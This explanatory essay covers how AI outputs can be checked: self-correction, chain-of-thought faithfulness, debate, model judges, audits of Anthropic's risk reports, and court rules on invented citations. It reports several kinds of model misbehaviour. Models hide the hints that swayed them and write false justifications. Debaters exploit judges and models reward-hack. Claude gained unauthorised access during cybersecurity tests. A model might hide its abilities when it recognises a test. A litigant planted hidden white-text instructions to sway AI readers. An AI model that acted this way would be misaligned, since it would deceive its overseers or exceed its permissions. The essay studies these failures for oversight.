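Developers now train models to check their work as they go. In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the model earns a reward when its final answer is right, so it can gain from noticing a mistake halfway through. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) measured the effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Before the training, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After the training, it rose from 60% to 64.4%.

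The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and trained a model to grade its own proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that the model had tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate grading model easily found flaws in them. When the model wrote a faulty proof, DeepSeek therefore gave it a higher reward for marking the proof as faulty than for marking it as correct. With many rounds of grading and revision, the trained model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a math competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

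This training may mostly teach models when to check. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorted the steps in models' reasoning into types, one of which covers remarks such as "Wait, hold on, is that correct?" The researchers then nudged models that had only been pre-trained towards the right type of step at the right moment. This changed about 12% of the tokens and closed up to 91% of the gap with models trained to reason. Together with the effect of the word "Wait", this suggests that the failures Huang and colleagues measured came more from models not using an ability than from their lacking it.

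Self-checking now makes models much more accurate, so their answers deserve more confidence on average, but this doesn't show that a model's verdict on its own answer is good evidence about that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a small test in which models reviewed their own solutions to hard mathematics problems in a new session, looking for blatantly illogical steps. The researchers had confirmed such a step in 13 of 69 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model flagged all 13, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56.

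When the model flagged a solution, the chance of a confirmed fault rose only from 19% to 25%. The model raised no objection to just 16 solutions, and none of them had a confirmed fault. It therefore flagged every solution with a confirmed fault, but that result alone would make its warnings seem much more informative than they were.

Models also fail to act on problems they identify. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave reasoning models questions that lacked a necessary fact, such as a word problem without one of its numbers. Most of the models wrote early on that the question might be unsolvable, but they kept rereading it and rarely declined to answer. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of scoring, since scoring that always favors answering gives a model little incentive to stop.

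Mistakes at the start of a model's reasoning are particularly hard to undo. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step has a disproportionate effect on the final answer, even in models that check their work. More reasoning also helps less when the model has misread its input. For example, a model that has miscounted the mugs in a picture can check its addition without finding the mistake. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models on easy questions and found that extra reasoning improved answers about text far more than answers about pictures.

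Careful-sounding phrases are not a reliable guide either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) argues that training can make a behaviour more common without making it a sign of a right answer. The words "let me double-check" don't show that the model checked anything. Even extensive checking leaves some errors. Any checks OpenAI's unreleased model made on its mathematics manuscripts missed the sign error.

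### Does the reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text, the chain of thought, faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Nobody can simply read the true causes off a large network to compare them, so researchers usually plant one:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question, and the model chooses, say, option B.
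2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model now chooses C, the hint probably made the difference.
4. They look for any mention of the hint in the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint.

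Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava criticized the hint test in July 2026, arguing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. If a hint leads a model to look harder at option C, and the model then gives its real reasons for choosing C, the text is incomplete but not false. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. So the 25% and 39% figures are good evidence that models leave out influences on their answers, but they don't show that the rest of the reasoning was invented.

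It also matters which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separated the reasoning that models write first from the answer they then give to the user. It examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
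| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read the reasoning would have found the hint in nearly 88% of these cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the answer, as most users do. These models did much better than the two Chen's team tested, though the hints and counting methods may also have differed.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and, separately, whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and supported each answer with a plausible argument. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and a consistent bias towards "yes" or "no" explains the answers better than the arguments do. The paper found this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet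 with its reasoning switched on. A model can therefore do very well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

### Less reasoning on the page

A model's reasoning can support its answer only if the model states that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading models' reasoning could be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at what they do. It also says researchers worry that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative.

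OpenAI has since studied how this changed across its own models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026). Inc. Russia reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues found that this ability closely follows improvements in pre-training, so it may be hard to avoid as models get better. Design choices and the cost of computing also contribute. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and its work is easier to follow, but it needs more computing power for each answer.

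According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI changed its models so that they can do more computation before producing each token of reasoning. This seems to make them more capable, but it also means that more of the work doesn't appear in the written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has found a similar trend in its tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

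### When faithfulness matters

An argument can be good even if it played no part in producing the answer. If a model recalls from its training text that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, and then writes out a division by 193,707,721 that it never used, the division still proves the claim. A reader who can follow every step of a proof therefore doesn't need to know whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

The court claim, "I searched the database and found this case," is different because it describes what the model did. If no search took place, the sentence gives the lawyer no reason to believe that the case exists. Her best protection is a search record that the model didn't write, like the signed tool records in Basu's system.

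Faithfulness also matters for the dose claim. Suppose a doctor types that she is thinking of 400 mg and asks whether that is right, and the model agrees and gives three true reasons. If her suggestion produced the agreement, she hasn't received a second opinion, although the answer reads like one. The reasons could also leave out a fact that favours 200 mg. Such an omission can't make the conclusion of a proof false, but medical arguments are seldom proofs, and a missing fact can change the answer about which dose is probably safe.

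She could learn more by asking without naming a dose. She could also ask separately for the best case against 400 mg, then judge the reasons on both sides herself. This way she uses the model as a source of considerations, some of which she can check, and doesn't need its reasoning to be a true account of anything.

### Certifying a source with itself

Philosophers have a general objection to all three kinds of support. William Alston described it in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose someone wants to show that her eyesight is reliable. She looks at a cup and believes there is a cup, then notes that there is one. After many such successes, she concludes that her eyesight is nearly always right.

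The conclusion isn't one of her premises, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary way. But she used her eyesight to establish that there was a cup each time, so in practice she had to rely on the conclusion. Alston thought such an argument could still justify her belief if her eyesight was reliable. He also saw that anyone who trusts a crystal ball could argue for it in the same way, so the argument can't help a person decide which sources to trust.

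Jonathan Vogel, in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), used a similar example against reliabilism. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this many times, never checks the tank in any other way, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge does work, reliabilism seems to imply that she gains knowledge at every step, but she has plainly learned nothing about whether it works.

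In 2002, Stewart Cohen called the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. Someone sees a table that looks red, believes it is red, and infers that it isn't a white table under a red light, without checking the lighting. If people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, they can reach such conclusions too easily. But if they must first know the source is reliable, it is hard to see how they could ever start. Kumārila pressed the second difficulty against his opponents, and Jayanta's complaint that a new cognition can't show its own truth is close to the first.

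It is easy to mistake a model's agreement with itself for confirmation of its answers. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether its cases were real made this mistake. So does someone who asks a model for 100 answers, has the same model mark them, and reports the mark as its accuracy.

The comparison is too harsh for some self-checks, though, because they can expose some unreliable answers without outside help. Roxanne's procedure can never reveal a fault in the gauge, since she always takes its reading as the truth. Semantic entropy can reveal a problem when a model gives ten different answers to one question, because they can't all be right. A review can also find a real contradiction in a proof. But these checks can't establish on their own that the answers which pass are true, because a model that makes the same mistake consistently would pass too.

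### Testing the signal from outside

Roxanne could test her gauge by filling the tank from a measured can. Once enough readings had matched, she could rely on the gauge without opening the tank, and that would not be circular. People can likewise test a model's confidence, its reviews of its own work or the entropy of its answers against answers checked independently.

Suppose a law firm collects 1,000 of a model's citations, looks up every one, and finds that 800 are right. It also records the entropy of each. In this invented example, the entropy was low for 720 of the right citations and 60 of the wrong ones:

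| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| High entropy | 80 | 140 | 36% |
| All citations | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Low entropy is now evidence that a citation is right, so a lawyer who sees it can raise her confidence in a new citation from 80% to 92%. If the entropy is high, she should lower her confidence to 36%. She doesn't have to assume that the model has any insight into its own workings, just as Roxanne doesn't have to assume that a gauge does. She only needs to know that low entropy went with right answers when someone else checked them. She still has to look up the case before citing it in a court filing, because 60 wrong citations also had low entropy and 92% confidence is not enough.

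Vogel's objection doesn't apply to this procedure, because the firm learned about the citations from a database of judgments and not from the model. Someone could ask why the firm trusts the database, but people can nearly always test a model against something other than the same model. By contrast, they can't test all their senses at once without using any of them, which is why Alston thought that some circularity was unavoidable for perception as a whole.

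Like any track record, this evidence applies only to the kind of question and the version of the model that the firm tested. Training can also make the signals less reliable, as it did with GPT-4's calibration. If developers reward a model for sounding sure, or for giving the same answer every time, its confidence will rise and its entropy will fall whether or not it has become more accurate. The firm would then have to look up a new set of citations before it could use either signal again.

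For some claims, testers have no known answer to compare with the model's confidence signal when they need one. A hospital can find out whether a model's confidence about doses was justified only after patients have taken the medicine, and few hospitals would give patients doubtful doses to test it. When no expert can yet answer a question, testers have to measure the signal on questions with known answers and assume that it is equally reliable on harder ones.

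## What happens when the checkers also err?

When a law firm checks a model's citations against a database, the people looking them up can misread a date or open the wrong case. A second person could check their work, and a third could check the second's, but people stop after a few rounds, as Kumārila observed. How many errors remain depends on how accurate each check is and whether the checks miss the same errors.

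### Two checks that miss the same errors

Suppose a model produces 1,000 citations and 50 of them are wrong. A trainee looks them all up and misses 10% of the errors, so five get past her. A partner then checks the same 1,000 citations and also misses 10% of the errors. If his misses are independent of hers, an average of half an error survives both checks. But the errors she missed are probably the ones that are hard to spot. If he misses 60% of those, three survive.

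The partner misses five of the 50 errors in both cases, so his accuracy is the same. The firm therefore couldn't tell from testing the two of them separately whether to expect half an error or three. It has to record which errors each of them missed.

Adding more checkers may not help. Three errors could survive because about 2.9 of the 50 are of a kind that nobody at the firm ever catches, and each person misses about 4% of the rest at random. Perhaps everyone uses a database with the same mistakes. A third checker would reduce the survivors from 3 to 2.9, and a hundred more would still leave 2.9. If all misses were independent, a third checker would reduce the survivors from 0.5 to 0.05.

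### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a dataset of answers from 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, covering 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

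Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because many questions have one tempting wrong option that people would choose too. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models seem to share errors, since they would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong. That could partly explain why better models agree more. The models are old now, though the study gives no reason to expect newer ones to differ more from each other.

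The 60% in this study is the share of shared failures in which two models gave the same wrong answer, whereas the 60% in the law firm example is the chance that one fails when the other does. Both rates affect how many wrong answers get through when one model checks another. Suppose the checking model answers each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If it gets half of the questions the other model got wrong wrong too, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those, it approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the wrong answers. If it instead picked at random among three wrong options, it would approve about 17%.

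### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to mark another's answers because it is much cheaper than paying people. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key. Each of these judges overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Some judges also considerably overrated other models from their own company.

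A judge can show this favouritism without recognising or preferring the style of related models, so hiding who wrote an answer wouldn't remove it. Style can also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own.

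An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A judge approves 95% of right answers from any model. It approves 30% of wrong answers from a model made by its own company, but only 15% of wrong answers from a competitor's. If both models are right 60% of the time, the judge will score its own company's model at 69% and the competitor's at 63%. Someone who had measured those approval rates on questions with known answers could calculate the true 60% for both. Kim and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for every pair of model and judge, so someone still has to establish some right answers without using the judge.

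### What people do with a model's answer

Ferrario and colleagues cite evidence that humans and AI systems often make different kinds of errors, so a person might be better placed than another model to check a model's answer. But a reviewer who sees that answer before working out her own may adopt its mistake. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have noticed that it was wrong, and it makes the human check less independent of the model.

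A second human reviewer can inherit the first one's mistake, as the Chief Crown Prosecutor did with the invented decision *R v J*. Someone who reads a citation in a colleague's written record has little reason to suspect that the case doesn't exist unless she looks it up.

Ferrario and colleagues describe good reliance as adopting the model's answer when the reviewer was wrong and the model is right, and keeping the reviewer's own answer when the reverse is true. An explanation from the model helps only if it makes people better at telling these situations apart. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. The model then adds a persuasive explanation to every output, and she rejects half as many of each. Her overall accuracy rises from 94% to 94.5%, but 30 wrong outputs now get through instead of 10.

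Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can have this kind of effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, in which people judged claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two answers while the participant asked it questions. Participants were right 51.3% of the time beforehand and 48.8% afterwards.

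The researchers had the model defend the wrong answer as often as the right one, so a participant who believed everything it said would have been right 50% of the time. Asking questions gave participants no measurable ability to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one. In ordinary use, a model usually argues for the answer it has reached, and a capable model is right more than half the time, so believing it would beat 50%.

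Elasky and colleagues let the model defend its own answer, with weaker models as judges. The defence made the judges more likely to approve the answer, whether or not it was right. To counter this, the researchers added a critic.

### How debate is supposed to work

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The judge only has to decide which side's case holds up against the other's objections, not find the right answer independently.

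The lawyer who had to look up all 40 cases in a brief could use a second model that is rewarded for finding faults in it. If this critic flags case 23 as nonexistent, she looks up that case. If the model that wrote the brief then gives a volume and page number, she opens the volume. Each exchange narrows the dispute until she can check it herself, much as an interactive proof lets a verifier confirm a result she could not have worked out. But if the critic finds no fault, how much she learns from that depends on its record of finding invented cases.

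Debate depends on several assumptions:

- Refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.
- The critic can find the fault. This may fail if both debaters are copies of one model and share the mistake.
- The dispute can shrink to a point that the judge is able to check. A debater might instead build an argument that is persuasive but too tangled for the judge to evaluate.
- The judge's mistakes are not predictable. If they are, training debaters to win will teach them to exploit those mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking.

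In a 2023 theoretical protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computing, and a dishonest side gains nothing from having vastly more.

### When a critic helps

Early debate experiments used reading-comprehension questions about a passage. Debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage, because the debaters could quote from it, but the advantage shrank when the judges could read it themselves. So some of the benefit had come from finding evidence rather than testing an argument.

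Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the evidence. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was right. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The comparison is with a judge that hears only the solver's defence:

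| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The gain for the Qwen pair in the top row fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

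In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections, for example by working through a failing input the critic had found. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking of its own once the critic joined, summarising the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues describe this as treating the critic's speech as testimony, and it looks much like automation bias in a machine. Because both pairs lacked both a better critic and a judge that tested its objections, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

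A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This counts against the idea that the benefit comes from the back-and-forth. But code and logic puzzles may be unusual, because one counterexample settles a disagreement. A disagreement over a drug dose could take several rounds to reach a fact that a doctor could look up.

### Debate before human judges

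Carro and colleagues also had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the claims about little-known technologies, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the weaker models used as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that was just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

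The human result is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after. With so few people, 57.6% is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The judges started below 50%, so a debate that only left them guessing would also have raised their accuracy. The people who questioned a single model started at 51.3%, so guessing would not have raised theirs.

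Judges' confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. In a larger pool that included people from the group experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time in the 28% of judgments with the highest confidence.

These experiments, like nearly all tests of debate, used questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses questions without known answers, and reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. This favours the truth when those beliefs are correct, but not when both debaters have learned the same false belief in training, since they will then argue more persuasively for the error.

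Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly, compared with training in which another model scores their answers. In another 2026 study, debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

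### Does a bigger panel help?

A group of unreliable judges might do better than each would alone. In the same experiments, a confidence-weighted vote over people's separate verdicts raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Letting people discuss the question after the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion gives people a chance to adopt each other's mistakes, which voting separately avoids.

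Panels of models show the danger of shared errors more clearly. Carro and colleagues told some judges in each panel to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. When the seven judges were a mix of models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference for any type of panel, as one would expect if the judges share many of their errors.

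Judges in the minority sometimes gave way even when they were right. In three-judge panels of identical models, a minority judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In mixed panels, these figures were 19% and 26%. Forcing the identical judges to agree was worse still. It lowered the scores of panels that began with a well-informed majority from 92.6% to 81.9%.

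The mixed panels differed in other ways too. They included models that had done better than Claude Sonnet 4 as single judges, and the researchers gave their members different personas. Some of the improvement may have come from better judges rather than from variety.

### Auditing a company's own checks

An outside auditor can be useful before it reaches any conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth incident.

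Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding all four incidents is less reassuring than it sounds. The trainee and the partner catch an error if either of them notices it, but this scan could find an incident only if both stages flagged it. If each stage independently missed 10% of incidents, the scan would find 81%. A scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan finds other kinds of incident. And a Claude model reviewing Claude's behaviour might overlook what another reviewer would notice.

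The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that disclosures of this kind led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to "low" to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the new rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about.

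These claims could fail together, although they look like separate layers of protection. A model that recognised when it was being tested could hide both its abilities and its aims, and the tests behind both claims would be wrong. The report lists this possibility among its limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, for which Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages and code. Objections from such a review can be useful because people can check them, but approval is much less useful because a misaligned model might well approve too.

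Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. The main reason will stop applying as models improve, though good safeguards might still work.

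They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a "low" result is not evidence of low risk if the method would give the same result when the risk was high.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have rated the monitoring too highly, even with sound reasoning. METR's agreement rested mainly on limited capability, so the weaker monitoring did not overturn it.

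METR's audit relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it could reveal gaps in the argument but not errors in tests that the report described wrongly. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published.

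In May, METR (2026) had already reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence. The case drew on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it accepted it because of its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a major field.

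METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought that models from mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The May review covered older models, so better access may not fully explain why the November review was less reassuring.

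Anthropic redacted a lot this time, but METR had the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for part of the answer to how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating, and why.

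## How much checking do high-stakes decisions need?

No amount of checking removes every error, so people have to decide when to stop. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when

error rate × share of errors it catches × loss per error > cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are wrong and a check catches 90% of the errors. If each error that gets through costs $50,000, the check is worth up to 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $900 per output. If an error costs $500, the check is worth up to $9. Two organisations using the same model could therefore be right to spend very different amounts on checking its outputs.

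The rule also applies to further checks. After the first one, 0.2% of outputs are still wrong. A second check that caught 90% of those errors would be worth up to $90. But a second check can miss many of the same errors as the first, as happened when the partner at the law firm reviewed his trainee's work. If it missed 60% of them, it would be worth at most $40.

The cost should include any harm from false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, and each rejection causes $1,000 of delay, false alarms add an average of $49 per output.

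### Where the rule fails

People often don't know the error rate. If a firm has tested a model on 300 outputs and found no errors, the true rate could be as high as 1%. If an error would cause a $50,000 loss, the same check could be worth anything from nothing to $450. A cautious firm would use the higher figure, but it may have no figure for a new kind of question.

The rule works less well for irreversible harm. It treats one chance in 100,000 of a $5 billion disaster like a certain loss of $50,000, though a company that could easily survive losing $50,000 might not survive the disaster. It also lets savings in some cases offset losses in others, but those savings don't compensate someone who spends ten years in prison for a crime he didn't commit. For harms like these, it makes more sense to set a maximum error rate and then look for the cheapest checks that achieve it. When people can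 undo a mistake, they can often act on an output and see what happens, as Jayanta's thirsty man did with the water.

The rule can also give the wrong answer when the person who pays for the check isn't the one who suffers from the error. Suppose a research tool invents 2% of its citations, and a lawyer can expose any fake by spending $10 of her time looking it up. If every invented citation led to a $3,000 penalty, each lookup would save her $60 in penalties on average. But if only one in ten leads to a penalty, it saves her $6, and she is better off not checking. Her opponent and the judge then waste time hunting for cases that don't exist, and her client may lose. If an invented citation costs these people $2,000, each skipped lookup costs them $40 on average. A court could correct this with much larger fines or by requiring lawyers to look up every citation.

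### What courts require for citations

Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about AI-invented material had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly count has been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

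The database counts decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it doesn't measure how often filings contain invented citations. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. In October, it counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The median was $3,000 among the lawyer entries that recorded a sum of money.

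Some courts have imposed much harsher penalties than a fine. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer cited 60 cases in one brief, and 14 of them did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. He included another false citation in his response to the judge's questions about the first ones, and another invented case in a later brief. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who therefore lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

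Of the 60 citations, 14 were fake, so a $10 lookup for each would have been worth making even if an invented case cost only $43. The lawyer could not have known that rate in advance, but he knew about the problem before he filed the next two documents.

The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it. Her submissions cited cases that didn't exist and invented paragraphs in real judgments, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026). She also cited real cases that contradicted her arguments.

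New rules increasingly require lawyers to verify their citations, as judges already expected. California's S.B. 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires lawyers to personally verify every citation in a court filing, according to Medeiros and Ross's *AI in Litigation*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Other courts see no need for a rule about AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it. A federal court in Virginia also plans no standing orders on AI, but one of its judges has warned lawyers to expect sanctions for citing invented cases, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*.

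Lawyers have a duty to check the output even of specialised tools. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up sources before answering. The systems have changed since then, but the Sixth Circuit said in April 2026 that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

Different errors need different checks. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. This catches invented cases, but it takes a careful reading to catch a real case that doesn't support the point, and a service that tracks later rulings to catch one that has since been overturned. An argument that needlessly concedes something may cite only good cases, so only a lawyer who knows the client's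 position can catch it.

A lookup therefore becomes less valuable as models invent fewer cases, even if they make as many mistakes in total. If half of a tool's wrong citations are to real cases that don't support the point, a perfect lookup catches only the other half. Reading each case takes far more work than looking it up, but it may still be justified under the rule for the few cases on which an argument depends.

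Using another model to read documents creates a further risk. Medeiros and Ross describe a Connecticut case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, using white text on a white background, to make AI systems produce responses that favoured the plaintiff. The court withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically. A checker that someone may be trying to fool needs testing on documents designed to fool it, because its record on ordinary ones could be very misleading.

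### Evidence from machines

Courts also have to decide whether a jury may hear an AI system's conclusion. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or judge, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

An expert who relies on an AI tool must meet this standard. But a witness who runs a face-recognition program without knowing how it works isn't an expert, so it is unclear whether the rule covers the result. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

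A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same four requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it after reading the comments. The new text, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated" and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

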